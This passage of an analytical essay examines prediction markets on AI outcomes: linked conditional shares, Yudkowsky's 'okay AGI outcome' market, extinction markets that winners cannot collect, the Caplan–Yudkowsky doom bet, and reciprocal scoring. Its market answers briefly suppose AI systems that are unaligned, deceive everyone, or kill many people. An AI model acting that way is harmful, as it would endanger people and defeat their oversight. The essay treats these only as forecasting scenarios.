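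Bailey combines the joint markets into one market with four linked shares, much like the four-answer substitute that Manifold recommended in 2024. In his example, a trader buys 100 conditional shares for €50 at 50% and sells them for €75 when the price rises to 75%. In an ordinary conditional market, she can't safely withdraw the €25 profit, since an N/A would reverse it. With linked shares, she can make equivalent trades and withdraw all the money she put in. She keeps a claim to €25 that pays only if the condition holds, and she can sell that claim immediately.

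This removes most of the cost of waiting once other traders agree with her. But a claim to €25 is worth only €0.50 when the condition has a 2% chance, so the reward for correcting an unlikely option's price is as small as before. Bailey recognises that unlikely options may attract less trading. He also wonders whether publishing each option's chance would discourage people from correcting the prices of unlikely ones, although not publishing it may leave those prices to people who can't estimate the chance themselves.

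Linked shares make manipulation riskier. A commenter under Bailey's post noted that nothing rolls back a manipulator's bets. Someone who bought "Harris wins with Whitmer" to improve Whitmer's image would have lost the whole stake, instead of about 2% of it, when Harris chose Walz.

### One stake under several conditions

Harris could choose only one running mate, so at most one set of bets in the market would count. A LessWrong commenter proposed letting traders use the same stake under every name. A trader with Ṁ100 could then bet Ṁ100 on each of ten candidates, and Manifold would never have to collect more than one losing bet. The commenter thought Manifold had once considered the idea.

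Sharing one stake across the candidates nearly eliminates the cost of locking up money to bet on long shots. A trader who already has Ṁ100 bet on Shapiro and Walz could correct Whitmer's price without setting aside any more. If every candidate's price were wrong by the same amount e, a trader who bet on all of them would earn e on average from her one stake, because the chances of selection add up to 100%. She would earn the same in an ordinary market with the same error.

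Fees would still be a problem, because ten bets mean ten fees, and correcting Whitmer's price would still cost Ṁ3 to earn Ṁ0.20. Traders could also share one stake across bets only when the conditions exclude each other. They couldn't do so for "if there is a moratorium on AI" and "if a Democrat wins in 2028", because both might happen and both bets might lose.

Another suggestion was to replace N/A with a payout based on the positions of traders who had done well in ordinary markets. This would give people a reason to trade on Whitmer, but they would be predicting what those traders think of her, and those traders would have no better way to check their own predictions.

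### A moratorium on AI

An international agreement to halt advanced AI development is a natural condition for a market, and Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* gives a rough idea of how likely traders think one is. In September 2025, with 28 traders, "Effective international moratorium" stood at 17%. The overall chance of a moratorium could be higher or lower, because the 17% is conditional on humanity surviving and the answer wins only if a moratorium was the main reason.

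Suppose someone opens a market called "If there is an effective international moratorium on AI by the end of 2035, will the US Senate have ratified it?", and YES trades at 40%. If the probability c that the condition is met is 17% and the fee is one point, traders can't expect to profit from correcting errors of up to about 6 points.

The wait of about nine years matters much more. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a stake of 0.40 would have grown by 0.22 by the end of 2035. The break-even error is then (0.01 + 0.22) / 0.17, or about 135 points, which is impossible. Even someone certain that the Senate would ratify the agreement would do better not to trade, unless she expects others to agree with her soon and buy her shares.

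Mana earns no interest, so a rate of 1% a year may be more realistic for play money. A trader would then buy YES only if she thought YES was underpriced by at least 28 points, and buy NO only if she thought YES was overpriced by at least 39 points, because a NO share costs more. The price could stay at 40% even if the true chance was as low as 2% or as high as 67%.

A joint market on "moratorium and ratification" would help traders correct the conditional probability only if it was too low. At the same 40% conditional probability, YES shares would cost about 0.07 and NO shares about 0.93. At 5% a year and with the same fee, a trader could profit by buying YES if the conditional probability was more than about 28 points too low. If it was too high, she would have to lock up 0.93 per NO share for nine years to earn at most 0.07.

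## "If AGI has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?"

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's conditional Manifold market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, which closes in 2200, traders bet on what will have caused a good outcome if there is one. Yudkowsky wrote 15 short scenarios as answers, labelled A to O, and the list also includes a catch-all and a joke. The answers are linked, so their prices add up to 100%.

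The market had 593 traders, and the favourite was option J at 19%, in which something simple "just works", such as training an AI on human writing and then rewarding it for being nice. Option I was second at 18%. In that option, progress is gradual enough that lessons from earlier AIs always arrive in time to prevent a disaster. These prices are conditional on an okay outcome, so if the chance of an okay outcome is 10%, a price of 19% means a chance of just under 2% that AGI turns out okay because of J.

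### What counts as okay

Yudkowsky defines an okay outcome as one that achieves "at least 20% of the maximum attainable cosmopolitan value" that a positive Singularity could have produced, and in which existing humans don't die or suffer any other awful fate.

The Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence improves so quickly that the world changes beyond recognition. "Cosmopolitan" value is the worth of the future from a broad point of view that could count the happiness of aliens or AIs as well as that of humans. Yudkowsky's benchmark for the maximum value is coherent extrapolated volition, his 2004 proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree.

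To apply the condition, a resolver has to estimate the value of the actual future and divide it by the estimated value of the best possible one, but neither value has a unit. A spaceship launched today could travel at most 174 light years by 2200, so most of the value would lie far in the future, and the resolver would be judging a forecast of it.

Yudkowsky's description doesn't specify who would do this. One trader assumed Yudkowsky would do it himself once AGI existed, which is possible because he should still be alive if existing humans don't die. A commenter under *Manifold If okay AGI, why* expected him to ask the AI. A superintelligence may be the only thing that could do the calculation, but it would be no more trustworthy than McCluskey's AI judges. Another trader worried that people would decide too early, arguing over which story had come true while the supposed AGI was neither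 quite AGI nor quite aligned, and wrongly concluding that the danger had passed.

In the requirement about existing humans, "existing" could mean alive when the market opened or alive when AGI arrives. In story L, civilisation collapses before AGI and a wiser one replaces it. Yudkowsky adds that L will count as okay even if many current humans die. He wouldn't need that exception if only people alive at the arrival of AGI counted, so he seems to mean people alive when the market opened. But story A has no such exception, even though humanity holds off AGI in it until it has found another way forward, such as augmenting human intelligence. If that took 80 years, most people alive today would die of old age before AGI arrived.

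The description also has no rule for an outcome that isn't okay. The "if" in the title suggests a refund, and N/A is about the only sensible resolution, because every serious answer assumes things went well. By contrast, Manifold's market on the reasons for human survival to 2035 explicitly resolves N/A if humans go extinct.

Traders in a side market on Manifold put the chance of Yudkowsky's market resolving N/A at 29%. That figure mainly covers worlds in which people are alive to receive their refund, because extinction would leave nobody to resolve the market. In some of those worlds, humanity might flourish for thousands of years and still fall short of the market's 20% threshold for an okay outcome. The 29% therefore doesn't mean that traders saw a 71% chance of an okay outcome.

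### A fifth or a millionth

Several people replied to the LessWrong commenter who asked why 20% of the possible value should be okay but 0.00002% should not. One argued that both futures look infinitely good to us now, but that people living in the less valuable one would know they could have had a million times more. This person asked readers to imagine learning that their own lives could have been a million times better, and that someone else had decided the difference wasn't worth fretting about.

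The reply to this was an analogy about a man who plays Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket. If he survives and the ticket loses, most people would call that okay. Another complaint was that it seems disingenuous to say AI will very probably end badly for humans if "badly" includes hundreds of galaxies full of humans. Another commenter felt that going from extinction to a millionth of the universe was a bigger step than going from a millionth to a fifth.

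Someone, probably Yudkowsky, replied that the number was "arbitrary and personal" and that, given how bad things looked, 20% was about the point at which he would accept an outcome instead of looking for a better one. That is a fair reason for choosing a personal threshold, but it doesn't help other people apply it.

One commenter thought the answer depends on whether you ask how the people alive at the time will feel or add up welfare impartially. If you add up welfare, and it is proportional to the number of galaxies, the smaller future is a million times worse. This choice seems to me the crux, and it causes a problem that the thread mostly missed, because Yudkowsky's threshold is a share of value, not of galaxies.

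Suppose there are 10 billion reachable galaxies with 100 billion stars each, and humans get 0.00002% of the stars. If value is proportional to the number of stars, this outcome falls short of the threshold by a factor of a million. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of stars, it achieves about 68% of the maximum and passes. Two honest resolvers who agreed on every fact could therefore disagree about whether the market should pay out. To prevent this, Yudkowsky would have to specify a theory of value.

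The threshold also affects the answers' prices. One trader on Manifold thought that reaching 20% would be much harder than aligning the AI, because the best possible futures may be vastly better than good ones. If so, the market mostly measures which scenarios lead to the very best futures.

In H, competing AGIs keep each other in check and humanity gets a big share of the universe. Suppose that, if humans survive, J and H each have a 30% chance of being the reason, and other stories share the remaining 40%. Suppose also that the threshold is reached in 80% of the J worlds, 20% of the H worlds, and half of the others. The fair price of J is then 0.24 / 0.50 = 48%, and that of H is 0.06 / 0.50 = 12%. A reader who took "okay" to mean "we didn't die" would think J is four times as likely as H to be the reason humans survive, when the two are equally likely.

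### Answers that overlap

Story O, in which early AI makes civilisation saner and better at coordinating, has a note that it is "not in principle mutex with all other answers", meaning it can be true alongside them. A LessWrong commenter found it odd that only one answer had this note, and expected several of the leading stories to contribute to success.

Another commenter's forecast shows how easily that could happen. In it, a few limited catastrophes persuade more people to support a delay, and researchers use the time to work on alignment with help from narrow AI tools. People with enhanced intelligence join them if the delay lasts long enough. The forecast contains most of B (a huge effort and a delay), some of M (AI does the alignment research) and a little of A.

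Yudkowsky calls his market a duplicate of Isaac King's earlier one with different options. King's rule was that he would choose the answer closest to the true explanation, or a mix if several causes mattered. Someone cited this rule when a trader on Manifold asked why the answers in Yudkowsky's market were mutually exclusive. The rule may apply there too, but Yudkowsky's description doesn't repeat it.

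If the market resolves to a mix of answers, an answer's price doesn't give the chance that it is true. Suppose B contributes in 40% of okay worlds, always alongside two other causes, and the resolver splits the payout equally. B's price should then be about 13%. If the market resolves to a single answer, B's price is the chance that the resolver will consider it the most important cause, a kind of judgment historians still dispute centuries after an event.

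The catch-all covers "something wonderful" that no listed answer describes well, and Yudkowsky warns that its meaning may change if he adds answers. One LessWrong commenter wanted an answer in which humans treat AIs ethically and win their cooperation. If Yudkowsky added it and traders gave it a 5% chance, the catch-all would fall from 16% to 11%. Its holders' shares would lose almost a third of their value even though nothing had happened in the world. He could avoid this by giving holders one share in each new answer for every catch-all share they own.

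A clarification can move money in the same way. In story E, an AGI that nobody can align happens to want a universe full of cheerful, conscious life, and existing humans do fine. A trader, Elspeth, pointed out that careful alignment work could also produce such a universe. Yudkowsky replied that a different answer would then be correct, and in July 2025 Manifold added an AI-written summary of his reply to the description. This excluded some scenarios from E, but the word "unalignable" had already suggested that exclusion, and E was at only about 1% before the change.

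### Fifteen ways to be fooled

In the description, Yudkowsky warns at length about his own list. People tend to give a category more total probability when it is split into many subcategories and its rival is left whole. Someone might put the chance of an okay outcome at 20% when asked directly, but give each of 15 separate stories 3%, for a total of 45%. Each story is another chance to overestimate something that sounds plausible, and the short answers have no room for the reasons it might fail.

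He describes this as the counterpart of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which someone makes an outcome look unlikely by listing many steps it supposedly requires. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is only 11%. But some steps may be unnecessary, and success at one may make the next more likely.

One trader replied that good outcomes were even more varied than the list suggested, and that arguments for doom would have just as little effect on reality. The list can't settle this disagreement, because its prices must add up to 100% whether the chance of an okay outcome is 1% or 99%. Unpacking can therefore mislead readers about that chance without changing the market's total. Manifold also has a market that unpacks the reasons for a *poor* outcome.

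However, unpacking can distort the relative prices of answers. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, tagged answers C, J and M "alignment relatively easy". A trader who knew nothing and spread her money evenly over all 17 answers would give easy alignment 3/17, or 18%. If Yudkowsky had combined those three answers into one, she would give it 1/15, or 7%. At least one trader reasoned roughly like this, and was surprised to see plausible answers below 0.5% when an even split would give each about 6%.

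### Prices with no payout in sight

The prices of some answers changed enormously while only a handful of new people joined. Manifold had 582 traders at the first of these points, 585 at the second and 593 at the third:

| Answer | 582 traders | 585 traders | 593 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. Something simple just works | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| I. Progress is slow and gradual | 7% | 5% | 18% |
| Catch-all | 9% | 8% | 16% |
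| C. Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 13% | 7% | 9% |
| B. Huge effort and delay | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| D. Early AGIs work with humans on alignment | 11% | 1% | 1.3% |
| E. An unalignable AGI happens to be benign | 1.5% | 33% | 1.3% |

E's price rose more than twentyfold and then fell back. A big bet by one or two people is a much more likely explanation than a real change of that size in the chance that a lucky accident explains an okay outcome. E's rise also pushed other prices down. B fell from 9% to about 6%, as it would have if every other answer had shrunk in proportion. Someone following only B might have thought traders were losing hope in a delay.

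The prices were once extremely cheap to move. One trader noticed that Ṁ3 would lift an answer from 0% to 10%, enough for fourth place. Story K, in which a new and more easily aligned kind of AI overtakes deep learning, once reached 80% because a trader called Krantz had strong beliefs about it. Krantz said these bets were mainly meant to convey information to people who influence research. Another trader placed an order for Ṁ10,000 against K at that price.

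Somebody else called K's price "way too high" but described the market as a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people bet on what others will bet. Such bets can be profitable long before 2200. A trader who bet against E at 33% paid 0.67 a share and could have sold for almost 0.99 when the price fell back, a gain of 47%. She only needed to be confident that other traders would find 33% silly, whatever she thought about AGI. She may not worry much that Manifold will reverse her profit if the market eventually resolves N/A.

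The joke answer gives a rough idea of how much noise remains. It proposes that reality is so impressed by a long list of good outcomes that it makes them more likely. This can't be the reason for anything, but with 578 traders Manifold had it at 3%, above at least five of the serious stories. A trader who wanted to correct this would have to pay 0.97 for a share that returns 1 in the year 2200. Differences of a few percentage points between the less popular stories therefore mean very little. J's probability is more persuasive because it stayed between 16% and 23% at all of these times and at three earlier ones.

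### The other versions

King's original is about why humanity survived, which is far easier to check than a share of cosmopolitan value, although bets on survival have their own problems. It also has a rule for mixed causes, which Yudkowsky's description lacks. Most later versions address other problems and keep the 20% threshold.

Yudkowsky opened a second market under the same title in which users submit the answers, so that the list no longer depends on one person's imagination. The market had 349 traders on Manifold, and its leading answers were "We create a truth economy" at 15%, which linked to a market of Krantz's, and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" at 14%. An answer saying that Yudkowsky was solving the wrong problem with the wrong methods was third at 12%. Lower-ranked answers included more serious proposals, such as the idea that human values are simple enough for imperfect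 alignment to capture them. Another answer, at 1.9%, was that nobody ever builds AGI, which contradicts the question's condition. Open submission filled the gaps in the list but also let people use answers as advertisements, and traders had little reason to bet against them because the market would not pay out for generations.

Christopher King's version addresses a flaw in Manifold's early software. As a LessWrong commenter explained, traders in a multiple-choice market could sell only shares they had already bought, so anyone who thought J was overpriced had to buy all the other answers. King copied the stories into a market that allowed direct bets against each one. It had K at 20% and J at 4%. This is weak evidence that J's high price in the main market came from the difficulty of betting against it, because only 13 people had traded in King's version. People can now bet against answers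 in the main market too, and J is still the favourite there.

Bensinger had found Yudkowsky's options "long, dense, and partly overlapping". To deal with the overlaps, a trader called Tetraspace replaced the options with Bensinger's tags in Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome*. Each tag resolves YES if it is true of the world, so a huge alignment effort and slow progress can both resolve YES, and each price is again the chance that a tag is true.

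But the probabilities of independent answers don't have to sum to 100%. With 25 traders, "Brakes hit" stood at 52% and "Brakes not hit" at 28%. If exactly one of these must be true, a trader could buy both for 0.80 and receive 1 in any okay world. Over 174 years, the return is about 0.13% a year. The tags also lack definitions, and one trader asked for a list of the outcomes compatible with each.

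In Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060*, the creator dealt with the long wait for an outcome by resolving every answer N/A after about a week of trading. If humanity survives until 2060, the creator or another moderator will undo the N/A, restore the old positions, and ask experts to grade each answer from 0 to 100%. If humanity doesn't survive, N/A is the correct resolution and no one needs to change it.

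The creator hoped this would work like a poll weighted by how much mana people were willing to spend. One trader objected that bad answers had almost no consequences, whereas traders in Yudkowsky's market would keep winning and losing as AI developed. Prices there can at least respond to news, but E's jump to 33% suggests they may often respond to something else. The 2060 market also pays out on answers that experts admire, graded against one another, which isn't quite the same as paying out on the true cause. Another trader doubted that anyone could identify the main cause unless humanity had only narrowly avoided disaster.

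## Extinction and survival markets: bets that winners may not live to collect

In Yudkowsky's "okay" market, every serious answer assumes that people survive, so the winners could in principle collect. Ihor Kendiukhov, another Manifold user, asked about the opposite case in *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*. The market closes in 2100 and offers 13 answers, including Anthropic, the open-source community and a project run by terrorists.

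### Assigning the blame

Kendiukhov's rules are more thorough than those of many markets whose winners could collect. They blame the developer of the AI system that did most to cause the extinction. The developer is still blamed if someone else was using the system as a tool, unless the AI played only a trivial part. If several systems were each necessary, all of their developers resolve YES. If one AI created another, the blame goes to the developer of the last system that humans designed. If someone adapted an earlier model, the blame goes to the organisation responsible for the final version.

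The last two rules can conflict. Suppose company A designs a system, company B licenses it and has it design a successor, and the successor kills everyone. A designed the last system made by humans, but B was responsible for the final system. Traders in an ordinary market would want a ruling on which company counts, but in this case no one would be alive to collect.

No answer in this market can ever pay out. If AI wipes out humanity, no traders or moderators will be left to collect or pay winnings. If it doesn't, the condition has failed. The description doesn't cover that case, but the "if" in the title implies a refund. Someone could still profit by buying shares and selling them at a higher price, though a refund in 2100 would reverse that profit.

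Very few people have traded in Manifold's market on which AI companies would be to blame. When it had eight traders and a total of Ṁ446 traded, OpenAI stood at 24%. With nine traders and Ṁ496 traded, OpenAI was at 48%, Anthropic at 55% and Google at 35%, so about Ṁ50 of trading was enough to double OpenAI's probability.

The prices also don't fit the rules very well. Each answer resolves separately, so the prices should add up to the number of answers that traders expect to resolve YES. The 13 prices add up to 365%, which would mean that traders expect the end of the world to require between three and four of the listed culprits on average. "Open-source community" was at 28%, while the nearly identical "A decentralized/open-source collaborative effort" was at 20%.

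In the LessWrong post *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov advertised this market and several others and asked people to trade in them. A commenter objected that traders in many of these markets can't benefit from a YES, so the markets are effectively "mana-weighted polls". The commenter still found them interesting, but advised readers to interpret the results accordingly.

There is a case for running such a poll. Nobody has a better way to bet on who would be to blame, and having to tie up mana may discourage people who don't care about the question. A trader who can't win also has little to gain by misrepresenting her opinion. But she has just as little reason to research the question, and opinions are weighted by how much mana people are willing to spend, which may have nothing to do with what they know. A poll is also unreliable when it has only nine participants and one of them can double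 a result.

Some of Kendiukhov's other markets avoid the problem because they cover events that traders would probably survive, such as a military operation, by 2030 or by 2035, to slow AI development. His post also links to another user's market on whether an AI that wipes out humanity will resolve the applicable markets correctly.

### Surviving until 2035

The Manifold market *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* reverses the condition. It resolves N/A if humanity goes extinct, so a share pays out only if someone is alive to collect.

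The description defines three main answers. An "effective international moratorium" sharply curtails AI development. An "AI winter" means progress slows because of technical or economic limits and there is no live threat of superintelligence. "Benign superintelligence" means people built one "and it turned out fine". A fourth answer, "Other", covers everything else, including a nuclear war that stops AI research and a superintelligence that is contained but not benign.

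In July 2025 a trader asked what would happen if a clearly malign superintelligence decided not to kill everyone, or if a plausibly benign one killed many people. The creator replied that either outcome would count as benign superintelligence as long as humanity was still here. The trader called this an "incredibly low bar" and bought YES. An AI-written summary then added the ruling to the description. The ruling contradicts both the original definition and the part of "Other" about contained superintelligence.

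Another trader asked what would happen if nobody had built a superintelligence by 2035 but one still looked likely. The creator said this would count as an AI winter, provided there was no significant political restraint on development. Under that rule, the market would resolve as an AI winter even if AI companies were growing faster than ever and expected to build a superintelligence in 2036.

These rulings made the market much easier to resolve. The resolver mostly has to check whether a superintelligence exists and, if not, whether governments have held AI back. The resolver doesn't have to decide whether a superintelligence is good or estimate a fraction of cosmopolitan value. But the names of the answers are now misleading. The 27% for "Benign superintelligence" includes worlds in which an AI killed billions of people and then stopped. Renaming that answer "Superintelligence exists"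 would have fixed this.

Traders probably did not take the new meanings into account. After both rulings, when the Manifold market had 27 traders, "AI winter" was at 42% and "Other" was at 13%. After one more trader joined and about Ṁ120 more was traded, "AI winter" had fallen to 33% and "Other" had risen to 23%, although the rulings had left "Other" with little to cover.

### What a selfish trader would pay

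An ordinary market on extinction has no condition and no refund. YES pays 1 if AI kills everyone, and NO pays 1 if it doesn't. A trader who cares only about her own winnings has no use for a YES share unless she can resell it, because she will be dead whenever it pays. This corresponds to the case in the formula for outcome-dependent N/A where a YES answer always cancels the market, and the price is zero whatever the risk.

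The price in practice also depends on how long NO holders have to wait. Suppose YES trades at x, so a NO share costs 1 − x, and suppose money invested elsewhere would grow by a factor G before the market closes. If the trader survives, the NO share pays 1 and the other investment would have paid (1 − x) × G. If she doesn't survive, neither is any use to her. She therefore buys NO only if

1 > (1 − x) × G, or x > 1 − 1/G.

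The probability of extinction doesn't appear in this condition. Over a few months, G is close to 1, so selfish traders would push the price almost to zero. Over decades, they may not push it down.

Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page listing one Manifold user's markets, includes a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, which stood at 14% with 814 traders in June 2026. At that price, NO returns about 0.2% a year until 2100. A selfish trader who could earn 1% a year elsewhere wouldn't buy NO unless YES was above about 52%. So the 14% could be the traders' sincere opinion, or it could be far too high or too low without anyone having a reason to correct it. *scrooge mcduck's shortform*, on LessWrong, criticizes these markets and says that they trade "more like opinion polls".

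Defenders of the prices reply that people bet sincerely anyway. Mana isn't real money, so traders may care more about being right, or looking right, than about what they will own in 2100. Defenders also point out that several markets and expert surveys once put the risk at roughly 5–10%. This is some evidence against a huge bias, since purely selfish traders would have no reason to match a survey. But the traders may have read the surveys. And if a market is only as good as a survey, readers might as well use the survey, because they know who answered it.

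The forecasts on Metaculus, where nobody holds shares, haven't been consistent either. In the comments on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030*, a user called jack multiplied five Metaculus forecasts together:

- a 50% chance of weak AGI by the start of 2027;
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that;
- a 50% chance that the transition goes badly;
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe, if it kills at least a tenth of humanity, kills at least 95%;
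- a 40% chance of extinction after a 95% fall in population.

The product is 3.6%, and jack thought the true figure would be higher because the steps are correlated. Yet Metaculus also had a direct forecast of 1.4% for extinction from any cause by 2100. The risk by 2100 can't be lower than the risk by 2030, so at least one forecast was wrong or the steps didn't fit together. (They fit only loosely. A bad transition need not be a catastrophe, for example, as jack acknowledged.)

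On Manifold, jack also noted that YES holders could collect their winnings if everybody had uploaded their minds to computers. The criteria count only biological humans, so humanity would count as extinct even though the uploads still existed.

Asking about a disaster short of extinction only partly solves the problem. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* had seven traders and a price of 5%. Yudkowsky commented that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone, so the market is really about AI killing half a billion people "without disrupting Manifold settlement". Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 6%, and nobody survives in two thirds of those cases. Selfish traders would then pay only 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.94), or about 2%, for YES.

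Other markets resolve according to people's stated opinions. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* uses the next edition of a survey of AI experts. Traders gave a 69% chance that the median expert would put the probability of an extremely bad outcome above 5%. They should be alive to collect, but they are betting on the opinions of experts who have no stake.

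### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can also arrange a bet so that the pessimist is paid up front and the optimist collects later if the world survives. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. In return, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which are clearer than those of most markets. If biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", Caplan wins. The world counts as ended only if none are left there and an AGI outside human control is using most of the resources humanity could have had in space for things of little humane value. If a person deliberately uses an AGI to end the world, Caplan technically wins. An apparently normal world counts as normal, even if it might be a simulation or an AI might be deceiving everyone. The terms also cover heirs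 and the possibility that the official inflation index becomes unreliable.

It is tempting to read the odds as a probability. Yudkowsky receives $100 and pays back $200 only if the world survives. If he valued a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, he would break even at a 50% chance of doom. But people usually prefer money now. If he discounts the future at a rate of r a year, the break-even chance of doom is 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2:

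| Yearly discount rate, after inflation | Chance of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Someone who discounts at 5.5% or more would therefore accept the terms even if they expected no danger. Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky. In the comments under Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended.

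Sumner's objection is a good one. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3% should do that instead of taking Caplan's terms, whatever she thinks of AI, because doomsday would cancel either debt. The bet is evidence of her beliefs only if she can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Sumner granted that the bet was still useful for getting two prominent people to go on record.

Yudkowsky discouraged people from reading much into the bet. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He was jokingly trying to exploit Caplan's record by getting him to bet on the world's survival, and the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". The sums were also small enough that neither man needed to think hard about the odds.

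Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. If he expected a 10% chance of not getting paid in a surviving world, his expected return there would fall from 5.5% to about 4.6% a year. He could ask Yudkowsky to set aside the $200 in advance, but a pessimist who locks up $200 in exchange for $100 has less to spend before the end, and the bet was meant to give him more. The arrangement is hard to turn into a public market for the same reason, because exchanges depend on collecting stakes from strangers.

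A commenter called entirelyuseless had made a different bet with Yudkowsky. He paid $10 in 2008 and will get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. This is like buying a share in a joint market at one cent on the dollar. The bet pays only while people are alive, and it comes closer to the real disagreement because the optimist doesn't win if superintelligence simply fails to arrive.

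### Cancelled until 2060

The creator of Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060* accepted that such markets are mostly polls and tried to make a better one. He thought that most participants didn't expect humanity to survive long enough to resolve such questions. Prices in earlier versions therefore came mainly from people willing to lock up mana indefinitely and people trading on each other's opinions. He resolved his market N/A early, which returned everyone's mana and could attract people who wouldn't have waited. He plans to undo that resolution in 2060 so that experts can grade the answers.

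In the meantime, participants could earn site bonuses for submitting answers that attracted traders, and perhaps a bounty for an especially insightful answer. Fifty-six people took part, trading about Ṁ12,000.

Because traders get their old positions back if humanity survives to 2060, the design is equivalent to an immediate, interest-free loan of everyone's whole stake. Traders who answer badly can still lose mana, but not until then. For someone who discounts the future at 5% a year and sees an even chance of extinction, a possible loss of Ṁ100 in 35 years is equivalent to losing about Ṁ9 today.

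The trader who objected that bad answers had no consequences was especially worried about beliefs that benefit their holders outside the market. A researcher whose career depends on AI being a harmless tool could bet on that answer for a week and then get the mana back.

Another commenter thought ordinary loans would have been enough. He calculated that if everyone claimed the daily loans then available, only about 9% of the original stakes would still be tied up after two months. That implies loans of about 4% a day, since 0.96 to the 60th power is about 0.09. Somebody replied that this no longer worked because Manifold had capped how much traders could borrow against their positions. For traders below the cap, loans seem better than cancellation, because they free most of the mana and still let the price move. But a trader who has borrowed heavily and lost can end up owing mana she doesn't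 have.

Grading the answers could also be harder than the creator expected. One answer was that nobody develops superintelligent AI by 2060. When someone asked what would count, the creator said he wouldn't call an AI superintelligent if it gave people no reason to worry that it could kill everyone. Under that definition, if extremely capable AIs turned out to be obviously harmless, the experts would have to say that nobody had developed superintelligent AI.

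After the week was over, the creator called the market a "weird experiment" and wasn't sure that it had produced much insight.

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* also relies on later experts, but they would judge a probability. Its creator plans to ask philosophers, forecasters, AI professionals and any available superintelligences what chance people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction or worse before 2075. An advantage is that survivors don't have to answer zero and could say that the risk was 60% and everyone was lucky, although having survived may incline them to think the danger was smaller.

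### Reciprocal scoring

If expert opinion will settle the question anyway, there may be no need to wait until 2100. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with good track records into two independent groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. The organisers can pay everyone within weeks because the scores don't depend on the actual outcome.

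The hope is that forecasters will try to find the truth because they expect the other group to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning a choice that people can converge on without communicating. But forecasters could also converge on other answers. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. Once each forecaster expects the others to give one of these answers, none of them can gain by giving a different one.

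The laziest answers stop working if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the research and expects careful research to lead to the same answer. The second assumption is the difficult one for AI, because people who have studied it for years disagree enormously about the risk.

Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. Her best report is a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects others to say. If everyone's information is unbiased, she expects the others to agree with her on average, so she reports her honest estimate. But suppose she believes the chance of extinction is 40% and expects the other group's median to be 3%. If she puts nine times as much weight on the prize as on the truth, she will report 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 3% = 6.7%. Readers would see a panel in near agreement and would not know that her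 own estimate was much higher.

Private information causes a similar problem, because a forecaster has a reason to ignore a fact that the other team won't have. The proposed remedy is to use large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering the fact, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Forecasters could also cheat by coordinating with a friend on the other team, so the organisers should keep the teams anonymous.

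In the first test, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten things about the end of June 2021, such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. The experimenters told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters. They told another that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group's prizes went to winners drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error, relative to the control group's average and in units of its standard deviation, so lower numbers are better:

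| Group | Error in the best guess | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Most accurate | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters (17 people) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly did better than no scoring. It did about as well as rewarding accuracy when forecasters gave a single best guess, but somewhat worse when they estimated a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The range estimates seem more relevant to extinction, which is an extreme outcome. All ten questions were also about the next few weeks, so participants could look up recent figures and had good reason to expect the superforecasters to be nearly right.

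The second test was closer to the method's purpose. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid and how 13 policies would change the total. The teams couldn't communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, usually only slightly different.

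The teams' forecasts of total deaths were much less impressive. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Independent teams can therefore agree and still share a large error. The Covid death counts revealed this one, but a panel forecasting extinction would never learn of a similar error. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) nevertheless recommends reciprocal scoring for such questions, alongside ordinary scoring where the answers are available.

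### Self-resolving markets

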